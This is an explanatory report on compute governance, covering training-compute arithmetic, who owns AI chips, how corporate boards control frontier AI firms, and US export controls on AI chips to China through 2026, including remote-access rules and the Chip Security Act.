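# Compute governance and the control of frontier AI companies

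## Why computing power can be governed, and who decides inside an AI company

Compute governance means using rules on computing power to influence who can build advanced artificial intelligence and on what terms. "Compute" refers both to the computing power that trains and runs AI systems and to the chips that supply it. Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, needs so much compute that only a few companies can train it, and governments have begun to use this dependence on compute. The United States restricts exports of AI chips. Laws in Europe, California and New York impose duties on developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computation.

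Such rules come from outside the company. Within it, executives decide whether to start or halt a training run or release a model. They answer to a board of directors, and company law determines who chooses that board and whose interests it must serve. Control over frontier AI therefore depends on who has power inside these companies as well as who holds the chips.

### What a training run takes

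A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights. To run it, a computer multiplies and adds with these numbers to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. Training finds the parameters by having the computer make predictions on real text, measure the errors, and adjust the parameters slightly, over and over across trillions of tokens. Inference is the use of the trained model to answer questions or carry out tasks. The same chips can do both, and both are measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single arithmetic steps.

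A short formula gives the compute of a training run:

C ≈ 6ND

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and C the total computation in FLOP. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gets the factor of six by counting operations. Making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, or 2N operations per token. Working out how to change the parameters takes about twice as many, another 4N. The count leaves out the smaller number of operations needed to relate each token to the others in the same passage.

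Few companies now publish enough to fill in the formula, but Meta's Llama Team (2024), in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, did. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta gives the same total. The computation that Kaplan and colleagues left out would add only about 4 per cent for a model of this shape. The run used up to 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and each performed about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, some 41 per cent of its theoretical peak. Together they performed 6.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, so the run would take about 5.9 million seconds, or 69 days. A real run takes longer because of interruptions, and Meta logged 148 from faulty chips alone.

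The electricity is easy to estimate roughly. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, but the server around it, the network and the cooling add a great deal. Nvidia rates a server of eight H100s at 10.2 kilowatts; *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024) reports a measured peak of 8.4 kilowatts. Two thousand such servers, with 16,000 chips in total, would draw 17 to 20 megawatts before cooling. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, uses multipliers to estimate the power draw of a whole facility. For the same chips, these give about 27 megawatts at peak and 20 on average, or about 34 gigawatt-hours over 69 days. While it lasted, the run would have used as much power as about 16,000 American homes.

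Llama 3 is no longer a large model. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, thirteen times as much as Llama 3. It also estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. It puts the cost of the Grok 4 run at $490 million, but that estimate relies on public statements by xAI that were often vague.

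Applying the formula to newer designs also takes care. Many models are now "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for any one token. *UberWeb* (2026) still relies on 6ND but counts only those active parameters. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. For training on 17 trillion tokens, the active count gives 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while the full count would give about thirty times as much. A rule based on training compute therefore has to specify which parameter count to use. The total for a finished model also excludes the experiments that led to it. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), those experiments took more compute than the final training runs at OpenAI in 2024.

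Inference takes only about 2N floating-point operations per token, where N is the model's number of parameters, so a single copy of a model needs few chips. Total inference compute is large because many people use the model. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between serving its products and R&D, including training.

### Four properties of compute, and three uses

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) makes the fullest case for governing AI through its hardware. Nineteen researchers, five of them at OpenAI, wrote the paper, which compares compute with the other technical inputs to AI, data and algorithms. Anyone can copy a dataset or a published algorithm at almost no cost, but chips are physical objects, and the paper names four properties that make them easier to control.

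Large-scale compute is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts even before cooling, and its building can cover several football fields and needs permits and a grid connection. But most large data centres house ordinary computers, and an outsider cannot tell what the machines are doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software has distinguished AI training from other work with 95 per cent accuracy, using signals such as power draw and network traffic. Those tests involved cooperative data centres, and nobody has systematically tried the method on an operator who disguises the work.

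Companies may also split their chips between sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt training run spread over data centres near 23 gas power plants, joined by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. Each site would still average over 400 megawatts, many times the power of the Llama 3 cluster, so a frontier run like this would be hard to hide, though an inspector would have to work out that the sites belonged together. A much smaller run spread over many modest sites would be harder to detect.

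Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds the chips can keep others from using them. A cloud company, which rents out computing over a network, can cut off a customer. Sastry and colleagues contrast this with the US government's failed attempts in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. But the advantage shrinks once training ends, because the result is a file of weights that a thief can copy and run on perhaps a few dozen chips. Sastry and colleagues conclude that rules on the use of models cannot prevent the worst harms without rules on their development.

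The third property is that compute is quantifiable. An official can count chips, look up their speed and work out how long a given training run would take on them. In practice, hardly anyone outside the companies does so. Ansari found that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on companies' self-reported figures and had no independent technical means of checking them.

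The last factor is the supply chain, which a few companies dominate. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan uses them to manufacture the large majority of advanced AI chips. In 2020 it had about 90 per cent of the contract market for the most advanced production processes, and Samsung had the rest. Nvidia, the American designer of the H100, held over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors when Sastry and colleagues wrote. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) notes that many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, compared with between 6 and 59 worldwide for each of the nuclear goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls.

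Nvidia's position in this supply chain has weakened the most. Google's TPU chips now make up about a fifth of the world's AI compute, and Huawei has become the leading supplier inside China. ASML and TSMC are harder to replace. Even so, Ansari warns that the period in which so few firms make the chips is ending, and compares the time left with the time new controls would need. Meters built into chips to count their operations would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough to matter.

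What could a government do with these properties? Sastry and colleagues group the possibilities under visibility, allocation and enforcement.

Visibility means knowing who has compute and what they do with it. For example, cloud companies could report their largest customers, and an international registry could record each transfer of an AI chip. Allocation means directing compute towards some users and away from others, for example through cheap access for universities or defensive research, export limits on a rival state, or a joint project among several countries. Enforcement means using compute to make people follow rules. A cloud company might refuse a large job until the customer hands over its safety audit. More speculatively, chips could be designed to work only with a valid licence, or a very large run could start only after several parties had approved it. The authors disagreed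 about which of these, if any, would be desirable.

They also warned bluntly of the dangers. Records of what people compute can expose private lives and trade secrets, and a regulator that collected them would be a prime target for spies. A hacker might find a way to use a switch that disables chips remotely. Giving an authority more say over compute also concentrates power over a resource that economies and politics increasingly depend on. A corporation could capture that authority, or an oppressive government could abuse it. The first safeguard they proposed was to leave consumer hardware and small-scale computing unregulated.

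Compute controls cannot permanently keep a given level of AI ability out of reach, whatever safeguards are added, because better algorithms and cheaper chips make it available to more people each year. Some specialised models with dangerous uses also need little compute. Controls can still constrain whoever is at the frontier, as long as more compute keeps producing better models.

### Who owns the chips

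Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the combined share of all Chinese companies at just over 5 per cent. That figure omits smuggled chips, which may number in the hundreds of thousands, and the capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad. The gap is millions of chips, so smuggling on that scale would not close it.

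Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* adds up different types of chip by converting each into "H100-equivalents", based on its peak speed relative to an H100. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and perhaps 16 million were already running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The five leading developers probably used less than half of those. The rest served other AI companies and other uses, such as selecting advertisements and posts on social media.

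Owning compute and using it are different matters, and the difference has consequences for control. The estimates below are Epoch AI's, for December 2025.

| Developer | Compute used, in millions of H100-equivalents (90% interval) | Main source of its compute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Its parent, Google |
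| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | Rented from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | Its parent, Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | Mostly its own data centres |

The intervals overlap too much to say whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind had more computing power. The last column shows with more certainty that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they depend on. The owners of that hardware therefore have, at least physically, the power to exclude that Sastry and colleagues describe.

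### Who decides inside a company

An American company can choose which state's law governs its internal affairs, and most large ones choose Delaware. Under Delaware law, the board of directors manages the corporation or supervises those who do. It appoints and can dismiss the chief executive. Shareholders elect the directors and share in the profits, but they do not run the business and ordinarily cannot order the board to delay a model. If they dislike the board's decisions, their main remedy is to elect different directors.

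Shareholders' votes need not be proportional to the money they invest, because a corporation's charter, its founding document, can create classes of shares with different rights. Suppose a founder holds a tenth of the shares, with ten votes each, and everyone else's shares carry one vote. The founder then has 100 votes for every 90 held by the others, a majority of nearly 53 per cent. A charter can also give one class the right to elect some of the directors but almost no claim on the profits. This is how a trust or a nonprofit can pick the board of a company that investors have paid for. The board and the shareholders can usually amend the charter, so how long the arrangement lasts depends on whose consent an amendment needs.

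Directors owe the corporation and its shareholders fiduciary duties to inform themselves before they decide (the duty of care) and to act in good faith for the corporation and its shareholders rather than for their own gain (the duty of loyalty). A shareholder who believes directors have breached these duties can sue on the company's behalf in a derivative suit. These suits are hard to win because, under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors who were informed and had no personal stake acted properly, and do not reopen the decision. A board therefore faces little legal risk whether it holds back a profitable model for considered safety reasons or releases it after weighing the risk.

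A nonprofit corporation has no shareholders and may not pay out its surplus to insiders. Its directors owe their duties to its stated purpose, and the board often chooses its own successors. A nonprofit can own or control an ordinary business. It controls the business if it can appoint and remove the directors, and it can keep that power while holding a minority of the economic value. If a charity's board drifts from its purpose, the job of objecting falls mainly to the state's attorney general, who has many other duties. Donors and members of the public usually have no right to sue.

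The public benefit corporation lies between the two forms, and both OpenAI and Anthropic now use it for their main business. It is a for-profit company with shareholders, but its charter must name a public benefit. Delaware's statute requires directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit, but it does not rank the three. A director who makes an informed and disinterested decision satisfies this duty unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved it. The statute therefore leaves directors largely free to put safety ahead of profit but does little to make them do so.

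Only shareholders can sue over the balancing duty, and only if they hold, alone or together, at least 2 per cent of the shares. At a listed company, the threshold is 2 per cent or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. At a private company worth $500 billion, it would be $10 billion worth. The people the public benefit is supposed to help cannot sue under these provisions, and the statute appoints no public official to act for them. The company must report to its shareholders on the benefit at least every two years, but it need not publish the report or have it audited unless its charter requires it. Since 2020, the board and an ordinary majority of the voting shares have been able to remove the public purpose, unless the charter requires more.

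### Four questions to ask of a safety commitment

Companies and governments have made many commitments about frontier AI safety in statutes, charters, contracts and blog posts. Four questions help assess how much each commitment is worth.

1. What exactly was promised or required? A share of compute, for instance, means little until someone says a share of which compute, over what period, and whether experiments and inference count.

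2. Who can see a breach? Employees may know at once. A cloud company can see how many chips a customer uses and for how long, though not necessarily what for. A regulator who depends on the company's own figures sees what the company reports.

3. Who has the power to act? It might be a board that can dismiss the chief executive, a shareholder with standing to sue, an attorney general, a supplier that can withhold chips or a government that can forbid a sale. Knowing about a breach and being able to stop it often fall to different people.

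4. Do they have reason to use it? A shareholder with 2 per cent of a company would be suing to lower the value of their own stock if the safer course were the less profitable one. Sastry and colleagues saw the same problem with cloud companies, which earn money by granting access, and preferred that regulators set the conditions and leave the cloud companies to carry them out.

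## United States export controls on AI chips, 2022 to 2026

The largest use of compute governance so far is the American effort to keep advanced AI chips out of China. An export control usually requires the seller to get an export licence rather than banning the sale outright. The licence is government permission to send a controlled item abroad or to give someone abroad access to it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules and decides on applications. Under a "presumption of denial" it refuses nearly all of them, while under "case-by-case review" they have a real chance of approval. BIS can therefore open or close a market by changing the review policy, without changing the list of controlled chips.

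TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan, so a law that covered only exports from the United States would miss them. BIS controls them through the foreign direct product rule, which extends American jurisdiction to goods that foreign factories make with American software or equipment. Every advanced chip factory uses some American software or equipment, so a chip shipped directly from Taiwan to Shanghai still needs an American licence.

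### How the rules measure a chip

The controlled quantity is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × length in bits of the numbers used

Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by bit length corrects for that. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and half as many on 16-bit ones, so either format gives a TPP of about 15,800. If formats give different TPPs, the highest counts. Nvidia advertises twice the speed for tables of numbers in which half the entries are zero, but BIS ignores that figure.

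The main limit is 4,800.

| Chip | Calculation | TPP | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 × 8 | 4,992 | Licence needed since October 2022 |
| H800 | 1,979 × 8 | 15,832 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
| H100, H200 | 1,979 × 8 | 15,832 | Licence needed; case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| H20 | 296 × 8 | 2,368 | No licence needed until April 2025; licences again from August 2025 |

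The first rule covered a chip only if its TPP reached 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia gave the H800 the same TPP as the H100 but cut its links to 400 gigabytes a second, so it could legally sell the chip in China, which it did from March to October 2023. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

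In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the link test and introduced "performance density", which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a designer could split one large chip into several small ones, each under the limit. The strictest controls now apply to chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if the density is at least 5.92. Lighter controls start at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or 1,600 with a density of 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had an area of 814 square millimetres, a density of 2.9 and a TPP of 2,368, which kept it out of the lighter controls by falling 32 points below the 2,400 threshold.

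TPP also leaves out memory bandwidth, which matters a great deal for inference. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's weights, which take up 70 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion 8-bit parameters. An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes a second, enough for at most 48 tokens a second for a single user. The H20 reads 4 terabytes a second, enough for at most 57. Arithmetic speed matters more in a busy service, which answers many users with each pass through the weights. Still, the H20 had less than a sixth of the H100's TPP but was much more than a sixth as useful for inference.

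### From the first rule to the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS released the first rule on 7 October 2022. It covered AI chips, equipment for making advanced chips, and parts for Chinese supercomputers. A revision released in October 2023 took effect on 17 November 2023. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes it as an effort to close loopholes. A Chinese company could have bought restricted chips through a subsidiary outside China, so BIS began to require a licence for any buyer with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips were going. It also extended licensing to about forty more countries from which chips might be re-exported.

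Later rules targeted China's own chip production. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) tightened the limits on chipmaking equipment and extended controls to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. The following month, BIS issued a rule for chip factories because TSMC had unknowingly made processors for Huawei, which had ordered them through another company. Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a factory must presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless the designer is approved or the factory can show otherwise.

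The most ambitious rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, was published on 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It would have required a licence to export advanced chips almost anywhere. Eighteen allies and partners kept nearly free access, while licence applications for China and other countries under American arms embargoes faced refusal. Most other countries each had an allowance of 790 million TPP (total processing performance) up to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, which companies could exceed if they accepted detailed security conditions. The rule also placed the weights of the most capable closed models under export control for the first time.

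Most of the rule's requirements were to take effect on 15 May. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would withdraw the rule, told its officials not to enforce it, and promised a replacement "in the future", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The same day, BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips risked breaking American law.

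The promised replacement did not arrive for a year and a half. In the meantime, companies disagreed about which older requirements still applied, because the Diffusion Rule had rewritten some of them. Chinese AI companies with subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia may have bought Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without a licence during this period, according to Quartz (2026). On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance that the headquarters rule still applied. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026), that requirement dates from November 2023 and remained in force throughout. Nobody has published a reliable count of the chips that Chinese subsidiaries bought in that time.

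### The H20 and the H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that the H20 now needed an export licence. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion worth of the chips that quarter before the requirement took effect, and it wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments. The administration reversed the decision in July, and in August it agreed to license H20 sales in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. By then the Chinese government was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip. Nvidia's H20 sales were about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025.

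President Trump next offered a much better chip. After a summit with President Xi Jinping in late 2025, he said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has the H100's arithmetic speed and more and faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January 2026. It moved chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second from presumed denial to case-by-case review. Blackwell's B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, remained under presumed denial. The seller had to show that exports would not cause shortages for American customers, and it could not export more to China than half of what it sold in the United States. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, so H200s made in Taiwan go to the United States before China.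 They incur a 25 per cent tariff when they enter the United States, which gives the US Treasury revenue from each sale.

Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but shipments were trivial until August 2026. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, about half of what the H20 had brought in before its ban. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was no longer shipping the chips. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

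Chinese import restrictions were at least part of the obstacle. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) carries a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were held up in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. In July, Chinese officials had reportedly indicated that they might approve fewer than 200,000 in total, for training, and that they wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for inference.

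The figure of 600,000 chips comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At roughly $30,000 a chip, the stockpile would be worth about $18 billion, over seven times what Nvidia reported selling in the quarter. Intermediaries may hold chips from other channels, or the count may be too high. If the count is right, then by Epoch AI's estimates Beijing was holding back well over half as much compute as all Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025.

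According to the same report, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had meanwhile ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that needs no export licence, at a combined list price above $35 billion.

### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

For years, the controls did not cover companies that rented computing over a network, because those companies never took possession of a chip. BIS concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion that providing cloud computing capacity was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014. A foreign data centre could therefore legally sell a Chinese customer time on chips that nobody was allowed to ship to China, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

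Renting access to chips abroad was lawful, and Chinese developers made use of it. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that a Shanghai company, INF Tech, had arranged to use about 2,300 Blackwell chips in a data centre in Jakarta. The best-known supplier under suspicion is Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips (McQue, 2026, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*). According to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026), the Department of Justice is leading a criminal investigation of possible export violations, and US authorities say that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Since renting was lawful, an investigation of past conduct has to look at other questions, such as who really owned the buyer and whether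 the chips stayed where the seller believed they were.

BIS announced a new rule on 15 November 2026, filed it for public inspection the next day, and published it on 19 November, when it took effect. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency's press release, adds that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text, an unusual arrangement for an export rule. ("Super Intelligence" is the term that a recent executive order substitutes for "artificial intelligence".)

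The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts remote access by controlling chip shipments, and still does not treat renting as an export. Anyone who sends advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States needs a licence if they know that the data centre will supply a "significant volume" of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. If a data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator needs a licence then. Owners and operators already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". BIS will review applications case by case. Systems that recommend products or posts to online users are exempt, which matters to ByteDance.

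"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). At 15,832 TPP each, that is about 760 H100s. The Llama 3 training run used up to 16,000 H100s, and 760 would need four years to repeat it at the same efficiency. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s total 32 million TPP, and the chips in Jakarta total about 80 million. The limit is therefore far below the computing power used in a frontier training run, and it also covers sizeable inference and experimental work. The rule counts data centres that share workloads over a network together, so a customer cannot avoid the limit by spreading a job over several sites. It does not obviously add up what one customer rents from unconnected suppliers.

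The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Subsidiaries of American companies are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions. BIS also threatens import restrictions and harsher measures against countries that tolerate evasion. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which it stopped enforcing eighteen months earlier.

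Whether a supplier violates the rule depends on what it knows. BIS expects data centres and exporters to investigate who ultimately owns their customers, but a Chinese developer can rent computing power through a shell company, and suppliers earn more if they ask few questions. The law firm Morrison Foerster also points out that the rule's claims about the legality of earlier deployments for Chinese customers are contestable, so the courts may have to settle some of them.

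### Smuggled chips

Smuggling is harder to measure than licensed trade. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. They worked from court cases, press reports and online listings, and the wide range shows how uncertain the total is. The *Financial Times* traced at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips that reached China in the three months after the H20 ban. The Information, a technology news site, has since put Nvidia chip sales to China through one set of business ties at more than $7 billion, in a headline shown beside its article *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*. At $30,000 each, that would be more than 200,000 chips. The figure may include chips located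 abroad that Chinese companies used remotely, so it cannot simply be added to the smuggling estimates.

Chips also reach Chinese universities that the United States has blacklisted by name. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) describes their procurement records. Such records exist because a buyer inside China breaks no Chinese law and has little reason to hide the purchase.

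Prices are a rough measure of how well the controls work. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on China's unofficial market, three times as much as a year earlier. A Blackwell server cost more than 20 million yuan. These prices suggest that smuggled chips were not plentiful, but Beijing's import limits and growing demand for AI also raised them, and nobody has separated the effects. BIS has few officers abroad to inspect data centres, and Congress has considered requiring chips to report their location.

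### Do the controls slow China or build up its chip industry?

Those who argue that the controls slow China point first to quantity. American companies own most of the world's AI compute, and Chinese companies own about a twentieth. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Domestic production has not filled the gap. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg later reported that Huawei planned to make 600,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026. Each has a TPP of about 12,500, so together they would equal about 470,000 H100s, compared with the 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers worldwide had sold by the end of 2025. Part of Huawei's output depended on the processors that TSMC made by mistake. Officials told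 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, that Huawei had obtained more than two million of them.

Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, argued the opposite for years, saying that the controls handed Huawei a protected market. He said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to 50 per cent in four years, and by that October he put it at zero. Nvidia's software becomes less of an advantage as more Chinese engineers learn to program Huawei's Ascend chips, and Huawei's sales at home pay for its next design. The best recent evidence for this view is Beijing's treatment of Nvidia's H200. Chinese companies wanted the chip and could not match it, but the government kept most H200s out to protect domestic suppliers, so reopening the market did not restore China's earlier dependence on Nvidia.

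Yet China's drive for its own chips began long before 2022. China created its main state fund for the industry in 2014 and launched "Made in China 2025", which set targets for self-sufficiency, in 2015. The controls probably made the effort more urgent and certainly gave Chinese chipmakers more customers, but China would have pursued it even with free access to Nvidia's chips.

The effect of blocking Nvidia chip sales to China depends on whether demand or supply limits Huawei's sales. If Huawei lacks customers, each blocked Nvidia chip becomes a Huawei sale, and the policy helps Huawei. If it lacks factory capacity and high-bandwidth memory, it already sells every chip it can make, and each blocked Nvidia chip reduces the compute available in China. The high prices and the enormous order for weaker Nvidia cards suggest that supply was the tighter limit in 2026. In that case, the controls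 on equipment and memory do the most to delay Chinese chipmaking, while the controls on finished chips limit how much compute Chinese developers have in the meantime. This could change within a few years if Chinese factories learn to produce more with the equipment they have.

The gap between Chinese and American models is much smaller than the gap between their chips. Epoch AI found that the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average between 2023 and 2025. In December 2026 Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models on a broad set of benchmarks. In an October 2026 comparison of cybersecurity ability, Epoch AI put models with downloadable weights, the best of which are Chinese, six to seven months behind.

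These numbers, which opponents of the controls cite as proof of failure, compare only published models, and American companies hold back stronger ones. Chinese developers also learn from published American research and have trained on the answers of American models, neither of which requires many chips. A lag measured in months also understates the shortage of compute. Training compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year, so a developer three months behind the trend needs only about a third less compute for a single run. The shortage does more to limit how many experiments a company can run and how many users and agents it can serve, which benchmarks do not measure. Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have fared without the controls, but the evidence supports the modest conclusion that they have made compute scarce and expensive in China but have not kept Chinese developers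 far behind the frontier.

### Whether safety conduct ever mattered

The AI Diffusion Rule came closest to rewarding careful behaviour. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes it as offering large clusters of chips to countries and companies that accepted "safety and security mitigations". In practice, these were security measures against theft and diversion, such as vetting staff, guarding buildings, protecting networks and reporting where the chips were. A company could meet them without testing a model for dangerous abilities, and a Chinese company could not qualify no matter what it did. BIS withdrew the rule before anyone had to comply.

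The other rules depend on where a chip is going, who ultimately owns the buyer and, in some cases, what the buyer will do with it. The stated justification for the November 2026 rule is that advanced models could help an adversary develop weapons of mass destruction or disrupt computer networks. Safety researchers worry about the same abilities, but the rule applies according to where the developer is headquartered, and its one exemption based on use, for recommender systems, does not depend on the developer's precautions. Case-by-case review would allow BIS to make a licence conditional on safety tests, but the only stated reasons for the review are national security and foreign policy. The H20 and H200 decisions also involved other considerations, since the government granted access in exchange for revenue and made the H200 concession after trade talks with China.

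The rules impose no conditions on American developers training models in the United States. OpenAI or Anthropic can rent a hundred thousand chips in Texas without a licence from BIS, whether or not it keeps its safety commitments.

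## The Chip Security Act and checking where chips are

An export licence names a chip's destination, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has few officers abroad who can check whether the chip is still there a year later. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* how smugglers use this gap. A shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Some shipments hold a handful of chips, and others hold 10,000 that go straight into a data centre.

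The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require some means of detecting such diversion for exports of advanced data-centre chips.

### What the bill would require

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and four of Huizenga's seven original co-sponsors were Democrats. As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have given the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, 180 days to require a location check on every covered chip before export. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a looser version by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. Huizenga credited technical help from the Trump administration and feedback from industry in the committee's *Chairman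 Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026).

The blogger Laiba Rehman compared the two versions and disliked most of the changes (Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

| | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First checks | Within 180 days of enactment | Within one year |
| What counts as a check | A mechanism that verifies the chip's location | On-site audits, company attestations, location checks over a network, or another mechanism that Commerce accepts |
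| Duty to report diversion or tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| After the study | Commerce must require the mechanisms it finds appropriate, within two years | Commerce may require them, within two years |

The first version would have made any stronger mechanisms that Commerce approved compulsory within three years, but under the second they could take four years or never become compulsory.

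The wider choice of checks weakens the bill more than the later dates do. A network check can run every day, whereas an audit shows only where the chips were on the day of the visit. Rehman points out that "periodic" audits can be announced in advance, so an owner could have time to move incriminating equipment before inspectors arrive. An attestation is a company's own statement that it can account for its chips.

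Huizenga offered a revised text in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) makes attestations depend on proof that an American company or its subsidiary keeps continuous and secure control of the chips. Commerce could set different checks for different regions and companies. For example, it might accept an attestation from Microsoft for a data centre in Sweden but require network checks from a reseller in Malaysia. It could also waive the requirements, with 30 days' notice to Congress, if it found that they unduly burdened American competitiveness and conflicted with national security.

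The amendment does not apply to chips inside the United States, so a company that trains its models there would have no new duties. Chips already abroad would also be exempt unless somebody re-exported or transferred them.

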